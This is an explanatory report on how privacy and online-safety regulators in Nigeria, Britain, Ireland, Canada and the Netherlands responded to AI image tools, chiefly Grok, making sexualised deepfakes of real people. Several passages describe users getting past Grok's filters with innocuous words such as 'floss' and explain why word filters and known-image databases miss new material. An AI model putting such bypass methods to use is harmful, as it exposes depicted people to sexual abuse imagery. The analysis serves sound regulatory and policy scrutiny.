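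After completing an investigation, the NDPC can also order an organisation to compensate victims, account for its profits from the violation and pay a penalty. For an organisation of major importance, the maximum penalty is ₦10 million or 2% of its gross revenue in the previous year, whichever is greater. The 2% figure, which is half the top percentage under the GDPR, applies once revenue passes ₦500 million. According to Templars, failing to file a return carries the same maximum penalty, while filing late adds up to 50% to the filing fee.

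### An example: a dressmaker's app

Suppose a Lagos dressmaker with yearly revenue of ₦2 billion adds an image generator to its shopping app on 1 June 2026. Customers upload a photograph, and a model rented from an American company shows them in a dress they are considering. About 30,000 people use the app in six months, which puts the dressmaker in the top tier.

Before launch, the dressmaker should write a privacy impact assessment. It should treat the risk as high because customers can upload anybody's photograph, and a model that can change clothes can probably also remove them. If the assessment finds that customers could get round a planned block on requests for underwear and nudity, the company has to consult the NDPC before going ahead. It also needs a written agreement with the American supplier and a legal basis for sending the photographs abroad.

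As an organisation of major importance, the dressmaker is already on the NDPC's register. Its entry describes why it uses data, the risks and the safeguards. The company must report significant changes within 60 days, so it probably has until 31 July to tell the NDPC about the new tool.

In August, a customer uploads a photograph of a colleague and gets a picture of her in transparent underwear. He can't consent on her behalf, and she is unlikely to expect a dressmaker to use her face this way, so the company will struggle to name a lawful basis. She can ask the company to erase the picture, complain to the NDPC and sue for damages. The NDPC can demand the impact assessment and order the company to stop. If an investigation confirms the violation, the penalty can reach ₦40 million, 2% of the dressmaker's revenue.

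The dressmaker pays ₦750,000 to file the audit return on 31 March 2027, seven months after the incident. The return does not help the colleague, who has already complained. It would be more useful if the colleague had never found out about the picture. The NDPC might then learn from the return that the company launched the tool without an impact assessment, and could investigate without waiting for a victim to come forward.

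### The ICO's programme with AI developers

Britain's ICO dealt directly with the companies behind the most widely used AI systems. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies use to build their products, had changed how they handle personal data or committed to do so. The ten developers are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

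*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO set up the programme in 2025 and selected eleven companies after considering their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh company, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into Grok. That investigation was still under way in October.

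The company behind Grok, the product that had alarmed regulators most, was therefore not among the ten. Leaving it out was reasonable, since it would be awkward for a regulator to negotiate improvements with a company while investigating it. But as a result, the October announcement does not show whether Grok has become safer.

The ICO asks developers that train models on personal data to identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, enable people to exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The changes that major AI firms have pledged follow the same lines and include clearer information, stronger mechanisms for exercising rights and tougher assessments of safeguards (DIGIT, 2026, *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers*).

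Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the different purposes for which it processes personal data while developing a model. Apple said it would add details to its privacy documents about why it processes training data, its safety measures, and the filters that exclude some material.

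Apple's filters could make its models worse at generating sexual images, because a model trained on few such images is usually worse at making them. But Apple promised to describe its filters, which would not make them stricter.

It is unclear whether the programme covered image generation. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists five topics that the ICO looked at, and image generation is not among them: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights over their data, whether models contain personal data, and special category data (sensitive information on matters such as health or sexual orientation). When the ICO warned that outsiders may be able to extract training data from a model, the examples in Poireault were all text: email signatures, passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to a service). However, Stability AI is best known for its image generator, and several of the other nine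 companies offer one, so images may have come up under the general headings.

Even if they did, the programme mainly concerns the data that companies use to train models, while nudification tools alter photographs that people upload after training. If a developer removed every picture of a particular woman from its training data, a stranger could still upload her photograph and ask the model to undress her. Better rules on training data would help her only if they also made the model less able to produce nudity.

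The ICO has also acknowledged that developers' current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with British data protection law, and it is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government, according to Privacy Laws & Business. This is in some tension with the "regulatory certainty" that the ICO's William Malcolm had hoped for in February.

The ICO says it is monitoring whether the ten companies keep their commitments. Outsiders can check some of these themselves, for example by comparing Anthropic's privacy policy with the old one. Other changes are harder to verify because companies seldom publish their internal assessments. The phrase "made, or committed to make" also covers both finished changes and promises, so the number ten does not show how many companies have finished their changes.

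The ICO's work with Meta is an example of such monitoring. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on 24 November, chief executive Paul Arnold said that the regulator had told Meta what data protection law requires before the British launch. Meta then launched the product and committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as they develop. The statement is about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, and does not mention images. The same arrangement could work for an image tool, but the ICO would do much of its scrutiny after the public had started using the tool.

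The ICO's next steps in October also focused mainly on agents. It opened a six-week call for evidence on them and asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests. The responses will feed into guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Poireault quotes the ICO as warning that "we will intervene" if companies put people at avoidable risk or lack adequate safeguards.

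### Ireland's supervision of AI products

Ireland's DPC, the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies, has held similar talks for longer. In September 2026 it published a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. That period ended before the Joint Statement, so the report does not cover the DPC's follow-up, but it explains a method that other signatories could use.

The Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The DPC aims to influence a product's design before the company begins to process personal data, so that the regulator can identify serious risks before a European launch. It compares this to a sandbox, in which companies work through a new product with a regulator before releasing it widely.

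The method's timing makes it attractive for image tools, because leaving out a feature that edits strangers' photographs is far easier than finding and deleting the pictures it produces.

The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in those five years, according to its announcement of the report (Data Protection Commission, 2026). They included language models, facial recognition and age assurance (checking or estimating a user's age). Most of these engagements led to recommendations. The DPC says it secured significant improvements in four areas, including the protection of children. The report has a chapter on AI and children, but none devoted to images.

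The DPC supervised X, among other companies, in this period. xAI added the "Edit Image" button to pictures on X in the last days of 2025. Supervising a company evidently does not ensure that every new feature is safe at launch, possibly because a voluntary system depends on companies bringing their plans to the regulator in time. However, it is unclear from the announcement which of X's products the DPC discussed with it.

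The EU's regulators are also working on common guidance for a neighbouring problem, the collection of training data from the web. The EDPB has published draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. Jameson explains how they treat sensitive data that a developer picks up by accident. It may escape the GDPR's strict prohibition in some cases if four conditions hold:

- The processing resembles what a search engine does.
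- The developer did not mean to collect sensitive data.
- It was genuinely difficult to tell beforehand whether such data would be included.
- The developer takes measures to prevent its spread.

A developer that collected intimate pictures of identifiable people to train a nudification tool would presumably fail the second condition, and probably the others. The draft would help regulators more against the makers of such tools than against a customer who uploads a photograph to a general-purpose model.

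### Advice for schools, parents and the public

Many of those who make fake nudes of pupils are pupils themselves, so children need a different kind of help. Nigeria's NDPC runs Privacy Clubs and an Adopt-a-School programme, which Osasome describes as ways to promote digital literacy, online safety and the ethical use of technology among young people. The commission also works with the Child Protection Initiative Against Cyber Crime, which mentors teenagers. The organisation has also started a radio programme on online safety in Abuja, which reaches parents who would not read a regulator's website.

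Osasome does not report how many schools take part or whether pupils behave differently afterwards. Jersey's programme for young people and Hong Kong's earlier guidance on chatbots have a similar purpose.

Such advice can teach children to be careful with photographs, but this offers limited protection when someone can make a fake nude from a class picture. Lessons for potential perpetrators may protect children more. The Philippine regulator's August warning about using real people's faces is useful for these lessons because a teacher can put it in one sentence that a fourteen-year-old will understand.

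When a regulator visits a school, it also does part of the informing that the Joint Statement expects of companies.

### How the measures match the four principles

The table assigns each measure to the principle that it serves most directly, although several serve more than one.

| Measure | Start | Main principle | Who reports on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's rule on privacy from the design stage | September 2025 | Safeguards | The organisation, in its audit return |
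| Nigeria's audit returns as a benchmark for AI | March 2026 | Safeguards | The organisation, through a licensed firm |
| Nigeria's right to erasure | June 2023 | Removal | The person affected, by complaining |
| ICO programme with ten developers | 2025 | Transparency | The ICO and the companies |
| ICO monitoring of Meta Muse (agents) | November 2026 | Transparency | Meta, to the ICO |
| DPC supervision of AI products | 2021 or earlier | Safeguards | The DPC |
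| EDPB draft guidelines on web scraping | 2026 | Safeguards | Nobody yet, as they are a draft |
| Nigeria's school programmes | Before or in 2026 | Children | The NDPC |

Removal of images gets the least attention. Nigeria gives people a right to erasure, and the ICO has asked developers to give people better ways to exercise such rights, but neither regulator has set a time limit for taking down a sexual image. A person whose picture is spreading through a school needs an answer within hours, but people can disagree about how quickly "without undue delay" requires one.

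Transparency is the easiest principle for a company to satisfy and for a regulator to check, which may be why the best-documented changes are to privacy policies. Safeguards are harder to provide and to check. A company can describe a filter accurately and in good faith while users get past it with words like "floss", as they did with Grok. To find out whether the filter works, a regulator has to try the tool or make the company hand over its test results. If the regulator doesn't publish those results, the public has to take its word, or the company's, that anything has improved.

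## Canada's completed investigation of Grok

On 11 June 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) found that X Corp., which runs X, and xAI had both broken Canada's federal privacy law. The OPC held them responsible for the sexualised deepfakes that users had made with Grok, because they had not obtained consent from the people depicted or done enough to prevent the images. The companies accepted four of the OPC's five recommendations. They refused the other, which was to suspend the image tool and was the only one that would have stopped the harm immediately.

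According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026), Commissioner Philippe Dufresne had been investigating X Corp. since February 2025 over its use of Canadians' personal information to train AI. On 14 January 2026 he decided to widen that investigation to deepfakes and open a related one into xAI, and he announced both steps the next day. The June findings do not settle the question about training data. They also leave out non-sexual deepfakes, which the January announcement covered, so the treatment of a fake video of a doctor recommending diet pills, for example, would remain an open question in Canada.

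The Joint Statement appeared 39 days after the OPC opened the case. The body of the findings does not mention it, and neither do the news release or Dufresne's remarks on the day of their release. Dufresne had signed the statement, and the companies were still sending him evidence in March, so he could have cited it. But it creates no legal duties, so citing it would not have helped him show that the companies had broken Canadian law.

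Dufresne had a year to report but took less than five months, saving time by analysing the two companies together. The OPC relied on the companies' written answers and on public sources, and does not describe any tests of its own on Grok. Its findings are therefore good evidence of what the companies did and failed to do, but weaker evidence of how well Grok's filters worked by June.

### Why Canadian law applied to two American companies

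PIPEDA, the law the OPC applied, covers organisations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activity. It applies to foreign companies that have a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, and the OPC found that X Corp. and xAI both do. X Corp. counted about 8.8 million daily users in Canada in April 2025, and xAI about 1.3 million in February 2026. Both earn money from subscriptions, and X Corp. also sells advertising. Their terms of service apply to Canadian users, and personal information crosses the border whenever those users ask Grok for a picture.

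X Corp. has a Canadian subsidiary, but the OPC did not need to rely on it for jurisdiction. The Federal Court had already held, in a case about the website Globe24h, that a company can fall under PIPEDA without a physical presence in Canada.

The OPC also pointed out that X Corp. can handle information about Canadians who have never used X or Grok. For example, the person in a deepfake may have no account with either company and so may never have accepted their terms.

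### Why the people in the pictures had to agree

Under PIPEDA, an organisation generally needs a person's knowledge and consent to collect, use or disclose information about them. The OPC reasoned that a deepfake counts as such information because it appears to be about a specific person, even if what it shows is inaccurate.

Consent does not always have to be explicit. A customer who gives a shop her address for a delivery has agreed to that use without signing anything. The OPC's guidelines generally ask for express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect the use, or if it creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. The OPC found that sexualised deepfakes met all three conditions:

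- They concern a person's sex life, which the OPC treats as sensitive, and it considers young people's information especially so.
- People who post a holiday photograph don't expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image. Some of them did not even post the photograph themselves.
- The pictures can damage a person's reputation and mental health, cost them a job or give a blackmailer something to threaten them with.

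The sensitivity argument is the least convincing. The OPC wrote that these images disclose deeply personal physical characteristics, but an invented body discloses nothing true about the woman whose face is on it. Her expectations and the harm to her do not depend on whether the image is accurate, and either is enough under the guidelines.

Neither company had a process for obtaining consent from the people depicted, and both admitted this. They argued that the duty was not theirs.

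### Whether the user or the provider is responsible

The companies told the OPC that users "bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". According to X Corp., the user who instructs @Grok initiates and determines any use of personal information. xAI described the user as the one who collects, uses or discloses it. Both companies also argued that PIPEDA did not require consent because users act for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

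The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that xAI and X Corp. were accountable for the images users made with Grok, relying partly on the companies' own privacy policies. xAI's policy lists prompts, uploaded images and Grok's outputs among the information the company collects, whether or not they concern the user. X Corp.'s policy lists posts and interactions with other people's posts. Users choose the photograph and write the request, but the companies collect both, and they built, host and commercially offer the tool that generates the image.

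The companies' argument would also have left a gap in the law. PIPEDA does not apply to individuals who handle information for purely personal purposes. If only the user handled the photograph, and the user was exempt, nobody would have any obligation under the Act to the woman in it.

xAI gave the OPC another reply to this argument, which the OPC did not use. The company said that @Grok is in many ways "like any other user account on X". But xAI operates that account, and the account posted the pictures. If users are responsible for what they post, xAI is responsible for what @Grok posted.

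It is less clear whether the result is fair to the maker of a general tool. We don't usually blame a camera manufacturer for a voyeur's photographs. The users who typed "floss" knew what they wanted, and xAI's rules prohibited pornographic depictions of people. The companies said these "adversarial users" had deliberately bypassed the safeguards.

Unlike a camera manufacturer, which never sees its customers' photographs, xAI had systems that received every picture and request and could refuse any of them. One change to a filter also affects all users at once. xAI knew of the danger, because its own risk assessment had mentioned realistic images made for sexual exploitation and blackmail. These seem good reasons to hold the company responsible alongside the users, whom the OPC's findings do not excuse.

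The camera comparison also shows that the OPC's reasoning may not cover developers who publish image models for people to download and run on their own computers. These developers never receive the photographs, so the OPC probably could not say that they collect or use them.

Lawyers commenting on the case have emphasised foreseeability. Samra, counsel at the law firm Gowling WLG, advises companies to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. *A Grok and a Hard Place*, a bulletin from another Canadian firm, Torkin Manes, describes the platform as ultimately accountable for misuse it could have foreseen.

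That advice is sensible, but the OPC's finding on consent is stricter. If Grok makes a sexual image of someone who has not agreed to it, the companies have handled that person's information without consent, however careful they were. Taken literally, the finding means that a company whose filter stops 9,999 out of 10,000 such requests still breaks the law when it fulfils the remaining one. The OPC did not say how it would treat such a company, and its investigation of X and xAI did not require it to.

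An American court may have to answer a similar question. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that plaintiffs filed a class action against xAI in California on 23 January 2026. They allege that the company knew of the danger to women and girls and failed to introduce safeguards. Headlines collected by Berger Montague, a law firm seeking clients with claims over Grok, suggest that the litigation is moving forward. In September xAI failed to get a deepfake suit paused or moved to another court.

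### Can anyone check consent?

The OPC conceded that checking whether people in pictures have consented may be "difficult or even impractical" for a general social platform or a freely available chatbot. It did not accept this as an excuse, because the companies had created the difficulty when they designed and released the tool.

The OPC had already taken a strict view of consent in a case against Aylo, the company behind Pornhub. A woman had complained that her former boyfriend uploaded an intimate video of her without permission. Aylo relied on uploaders to attest that everyone in a video had agreed. According to DWW, a Canadian law firm, the OPC found that this was not a reasonable effort to ensure meaningful consent.

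Aylo changed some of its practices, but not enough for Dufresne. In March 2025 he asked the Federal Court to make the company get consent directly from everyone who appears in intimate material (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner seeks Federal Court order requiring Pornhub operator to comply*, 2025). The case lets the court decide whether an uploader's assurance that others have consented is enough under PIPEDA, according to Irving's *Federal Court to determine whether third party consents violate PIPEDA* (2025). If the court sides with Dufresne, a company that runs an image generator could not satisfy the law by having users tick a box to confirm they have permission.

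A pornographic website can obtain direct consent much more easily than Grok can. The website can refuse a video until every performer has shown identification and agreed. An image generator receives photographs without the names of the people in them, so the company would have to identify each person before asking for consent, probably with facial recognition. It would have to do this for every photograph that might show a real person, including the many that users upload for harmless edits, which would itself be a serious invasion of privacy.

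A company could more easily check that users have uploaded pictures of themselves, for example by comparing each picture with a live selfie. But this would also require collecting sensitive data, and few people would agree to that just to make an image.

The OPC holds that a company that can't check consent must have safeguards strong enough to prevent sexualised deepfakes. This effectively bans such images of real people. It would also stop an adult from making a sexual image of herself, but that loss seems small compared with the harm deepfakes do to others.

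Consent is a harder question for ordinary edits. Someone who uses Grok to add a hat to a friend's photo has usually not asked the friend either. PIPEDA's consent rule and the OPC's reasons for holding the provider accountable are not limited to sexual images. Implied consent may be enough for such an edit, but the OPC left this open when it confined its findings to sexualised deepfakes.

### The "reasonable person" test

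Even with consent, an organisation's purpose has to be one that a reasonable person would accept as appropriate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada applied four factors from a Federal Court case, *Turner v. Telus Communications*:

- How sensitive is the information? The OPC again found sexualised deepfakes to be sensitive.
- Does the company have a genuine business need? It does for an image generator in general, but not for one that allows sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented.
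- Could the company achieve the same ends with less intrusion, at comparable cost and with comparable benefits? The OPC thought so, because the companies could have built in robust safeguards before launch.
- Is the loss of privacy proportionate to the benefits? The OPC found that the harm clearly outweighed them, given the risks to the people depicted, the lack of any consent process and the weak safeguards.

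The outcome depends heavily on how one describes the service's purpose. Hardly anyone would defend a service intended to make sexual images of strangers, but X and xAI said they had never intended that, and the OPC did not find that they had. It asked about an image service "capable of" making such images. Most powerful image generators probably are if a user tries hard enough, so capability alone can't make a service inappropriate. The OPC's real objection was that the companies had done too little to prevent the misuse, and it used a test of purposes to judge how careful they had been.

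The OPC gave no figures to support its view that a safer tool would have cost about the same, and it said only that earlier safeguards "could likely" have prevented the images. The companies' conduct supports the OPC better than its reasoning does. Within 17 days of starting work on the problem, xAI had introduced blocks on all three versions of Grok while still offering an image generator. Those blocks were imperfect, but nothing suggests that xAI could not have introduced them before launch.

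### What the privacy impact assessments missed

As Samra notes, PIPEDA does not expressly require privacy impact assessments, so the gaps in the companies' assessments were not in themselves violations of the law. The OPC treated the gaps as evidence that the companies had released the tool without understanding what people might do with it.

X Corp. had assessed Aurora, Grok's earlier image model. It did not add the successor, Grok Imagine, to the assessment until March 2026, about eight months after that model's release and more than two months after the scandal began. The updated assessment mentioned an "Incident Response Protocol" for the first time but did not explain what it involved. X Corp. cited the events of December as proof that the protocol worked, but the OPC disagreed.

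xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that @Grok involved no new data processing and merely gave users another way to reach existing services. The OPC agreed about the processing but thought @Grok needed its own assessment because its pictures are public. If a user asks @Grok for a fake nude under a woman's own post, her friends and colleagues may see it before she does.

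xAI's assessment did mention sexual exploitation and blackmail. Besides its filters, the company planned to limit how many requests people could make without logging in. Abusers would then have to use accounts, which xAI could ban. This might deter a lone blackmailer who is afraid of being identified. It does much less against a crowd of users who make such pictures openly and for fun. xAI had not considered that large numbers of people might do this, and it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

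The technical safeguards had similar weaknesses. xAI filtered requests and results, partly by looking for words such as "child", and it used databases of known child abuse material. The word filter could miss requests that used innocuous words such as "floss", and the databases would not contain newly generated pictures.

### From the crisis protocol to the technical limits

X Corp. started its crisis protocol on 28 December 2025, and both X Corp. and xAI began searching for images that broke their rules. xAI introduced its main blocks on 8 January 2026 for @Grok and on 14 January for Grok's other two versions.

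The OPC called this response insufficient and untimely. Better filters take time to build, but xAI could have switched off @Grok's image editing on the first day and restored it once the filters were ready. People can reasonably disagree about how long a company should have to fix a filter, but leaving the tool on in the meantime is harder to justify.

In March 2026, X Corp. told the OPC that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the original number of violations, so the reduction could have left thousands of images a day or only a few. xAI provided no figures for Grok's own website and app.

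X Corp. also reported that, by 6 March, it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada. Outside estimates put the number of Grok's sexualised images worldwide in the millions. X Corp.'s figure is not comparable with these estimates because it excludes images that nobody in Canada reported. The OPC took no position on the total.

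### The five recommendations and the replies

The OPC sent the companies its preliminary findings and recommendations before publishing the report. The companies disagreed with its conclusions and said they were taking all reasonable steps, but accepted most of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Deadline | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies can show that their safeguards are sufficient to prevent sexualised deepfakes | Immediately | Refused as unwarranted |
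| Develop a formal process for anticipating and reducing other privacy risks of image tools and new products | Six months | Accepted. The companies said they already had such processes and would report on improvements |
| Provide an independent audit of the safeguards on all three versions of Grok, with statistics on how well they work | Every year until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
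| Document regular, proactive monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted. Both companies said they had carried out further checks |
| Report progress on clearer warnings to users and on better audits, impact assessments and tests before release | Three months | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports, with evidence and statistics, on the safeguards, the removal of images and the handling of complaints.

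xAI described several changes that it had already made. It had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing. It had also stopped non-paying users from making images and videos in the Imagine tab of Grok's own service, and limited what they could make in the chat tab. A paywall reduces casual misuse and makes users easier to trace, but it does nothing to stop a determined subscriber.

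The recommendation to suspend the tool may have been easier to refuse because the OPC did not specify how effective the safeguards had to be or how the companies should test them. Elsewhere, it faulted the companies for failing to show that their safeguards were "fully mitigating this issue", which no filter is likely to do. A maximum failure rate on an agreed set of test requests would have given the companies a clear target and the public a way to judge them. Still, the companies had not produced figures showing that they met even a lower standard, so they had little basis for complaining that this one was too high.

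None of the five recommendations addresses the people already depicted in Grok's images. The OPC did not ask the companies to find, notify or compensate them, and a woman who doesn't know that an image of her exists won't find out from an audit of the filters.

### Why the OPC could not enforce its findings

The OPC classified the case as "well-founded", meaning it found a violation, but not as resolved. It acknowledged the new safeguards but noted that the companies had described what these "will improve" or aimed to improve, without showing that they worked. At a news conference on 11 June, Dufresne said xAI was still violating Canadian privacy law, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. He said of the refusal to suspend the tool: "I can't force them to do it."

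The law firm Blakes describes the commissioner as largely an ombudsman at present. He has considerable investigative powers, such as summoning witnesses and demanding documents, but he can then only report and make recommendations. He can't order a company to change its practices or fine it. Dufresne told reporters that lacking these powers makes it "more difficult" to persuade companies to invest in privacy from the start. This is plausible, because a company that expects only a critical report has less to lose by launching first and adding safeguards later.

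The report put pressure on the companies, which accepted four recommendations that Dufresne had no power to impose. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), Dufresne called their commitments "an important outcome for Canadians" but stressed that the safeguards should have been in place from the start. The companies agreed to produce documents and improve procedures, but refused the one measure that would have interrupted their product.

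Dufresne can still ask the Federal Court for a hearing. Under Justice Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), a complainant has one year from the commissioner's report to apply, and the court can extend that period. The same rule applies when the commissioner initiated the complaint, as Dufresne did here. The court can order a company to correct its practices and publish a notice about the changes. Dufresne described this route as "lengthy" and "expensive".

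The court can also award damages, including for humiliation, but only to the complainant, and no victim was the complainant in this case. A woman whose picture Grok had altered would first have to file her own complaint with the OPC. The OPC could investigate it, or discontinue the investigation because it has already reported on the matter, and she could then apply to the court either way. She would have to know about the picture and be willing to have a judge examine it.

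### What has happened since June

The companies' three-month progress report was due in about the second week of September 2026, and the first quarterly report at around the same time. Neither appears to be public, but the companies may still have met the deadline, because they had agreed to report to the OPC, not to the public. The six-month deadlines fall in about the second week of December.

The OPC does not seem to have taken X or xAI to court either, but its record suggests that it is too early to conclude much from this. The OPC completed an investigation of Google on 27 August 2025, after someone complained about old articles in search results for their name. It announced its court application a year and a day later, according to the OPC's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court in connection with search engine* (2026). It also waited about a year in the Aylo case. If Dufresne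 follows the same pattern with Grok, he will decide whether to go to court around June 2027, after seeing several quarterly reports and perhaps the first audit.

Until then, outsiders have little way to tell whether the companies are keeping their promises. The OPC could help by publishing the statistics, even if it had to omit details that would help people evade the filters.

### The bill that would add fines and orders

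Four days after the OPC published its findings, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. *PIPEDA Replacement Tabled in House of Commons* (2026), a summary for Canadian technology lawyers, explains how the bill would change enforcement. A privacy commissioner could propose orders and penalties after an investigation. If the company objected, a new commission would hold a hearing and could confirm, change or cancel them. The maximum penalty would be C$10 million or 3% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines could be higher.

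The commission could also issue interim orders in urgent cases. This power might have made the biggest difference with Grok, because a regulator could have tried to suspend @Grok's image editing in the first days of January, when users were making the pictures, instead of recommending a suspension five months later.

Dufresne had asked for the power to issue orders and fines, but the bill would give it to a new privacy commissioner inside the commission that would also enforce online safety rules, according to The Canadian Press' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* (2026). OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, objects in its campaign *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would answer to the minister who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. The present commissioner answers to Parliament. The objection has some force in a case like this one,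 where the regulator would have to decide whether to suspend a major AI company's product.

In late August, the bill was still awaiting debate at second reading, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that law professor Michael Geist does not expect it to take effect until about 2030. If he is right, the ordinary deadline for taking X and xAI to court under the present law will pass about three years before then.

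## Investigations and orders in the UK, Ireland and other countries

The British and Irish privacy regulators both opened cases on Grok's images in February 2026, and neither appears to have announced a finding by early December. In March, a Dutch court ordered X and xAI to stop making sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, after a foundation that opposes online abuse sued.

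The Joint Statement can't have prompted any of these cases, or an investigation by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, because they all began before it appeared on 23 February.

| Body | Law and question | Highest sanction | Up to 23 February 2026 | After 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act: did X assess and limit the risk of illegal content? | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | Opened 12 January | Narrowed 14 October, still open |
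| ICO (UK) | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act: did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and build in safeguards? | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Opened 3 February | Still open 8 October |
| DPC (Ireland) | GDPR: did X have a legal basis, a safe design and a prior risk assessment? | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Notified X 16 February | No public step apparent |
| Amsterdam District Court | GDPR and Dutch tort law: should X and xAI have to stop the images at once? | €100,000 a day, up to €10 million per company | Application 19 February | Ban ordered 26 March |

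The European cases mostly concern a different company from the Canadian case. X Corp. runs X in North America, while an Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), runs it in Britain and the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

### The ICO's investigation of X and xAI

On 7 January the ICO contacted XIUC and xAI about the reports of sexual images. On 3 February the ICO (2026) announced formal investigations into both companies. It is examining whether they processed personal data "lawfully, fairly and transparently" and whether they built appropriate safeguards into Grok.

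A company could pass one of these tests and fail the other. xAI might have a legal basis for handling a photograph when a user wants the background removed, and still have broken the law by releasing an editor that undressed people on request. Strong filters would not excuse a company that had no legal basis for using the photographs.

The ICO can demand information, inspect a company's practices, order it to change them and fine it. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above £437.5 million. An order may matter more than a fine, because the ICO could require the companies to change or suspend Grok's image tools in Britain, which Canada's commissioner could only recommend. The ICO must first be satisfied that a company has broken the law.

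When the ICO opened the case in February, it said it had "not reached a view" on whether there was enough evidence of an infringement. If it finds enough evidence, the companies can respond before it makes a final decision. The investigation was still under way on 8 October, according to Stan.

The ICO also said in February that it would not comment further while it investigated. This probably explains why William Malcolm did not mention Grok when the ICO announced the Joint Statement 20 days later, on 23 February. His promise of action that day repeated almost word for word one that the ICO had made about X and xAI in the Grok announcement, although it sounded like a new warning to the whole industry.

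The open case shows that the ICO thinks British data protection law applies to Grok's pictures and that the matter is serious enough to investigate. It is not evidence that X or xAI broke the law. The Canadian findings can't settle that question for Britain either, because they depended heavily on consent, while the UK GDPR also accepts other legal bases, such as a company's legitimate interests.

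### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom is not a data protection authority and did not sign the Joint Statement, but it opened its case three weeks before the ICO did. According to Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the worst kinds (including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material), and take illegal content down swiftly once they know about it.

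These duties had applied since March 2025, nine months before xAI added the "Edit Image" button to pictures on X. Ofcom can fine a company that breaches them. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it.

Ofcom also considered investigating xAI. On 12 January it said that it had received a reply from xAI three days earlier and was assessing whether the company might have broken the Act. On 3 February it decided that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that doesn't let users share content with each other, is not a search service and can't generate pornography.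 Ofcom was still considering a separate case on whether Grok checks its users' ages properly.

Suppose a man in Leeds uses Grok's website to make a fake nude of his former girlfriend and emails it to his friends. Ofcom can investigate whether the site checked his age, but that doesn't help her. The ICO can investigate whether xAI had any right to use her photograph. If he posts the picture on X instead, Ofcom can also examine how X dealt with it. The ICO's case therefore covers private images that Ofcom's does not, which is a good reason to have both.

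On 17 February Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. Its researchers were to use Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices during February and March. This should give Ofcom first-hand observations of the product, which the Canadian findings lack. But the companies had introduced their main blocks in January, so the audit can't show how easily people got sexual images from Grok at the height of the episode. Ofcom's case page gives no results.

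### What Ofcom dropped in October

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including the duty to let users report it and complain. It set aside the duties to protect children from harmful but legal content, mainly pornography.

Ofcom found that accounts without a completed age check could, under specific conditions, see pornography on X that should have been behind an age gate. X changed its system immediately after Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led it to open the case.

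The duties Ofcom set aside protect children who look at X. Ofcom made no findings on them and may return to them if new information comes to light. It is still investigating whether X met its duties on child sexual abuse material, which includes fake nudes of children.

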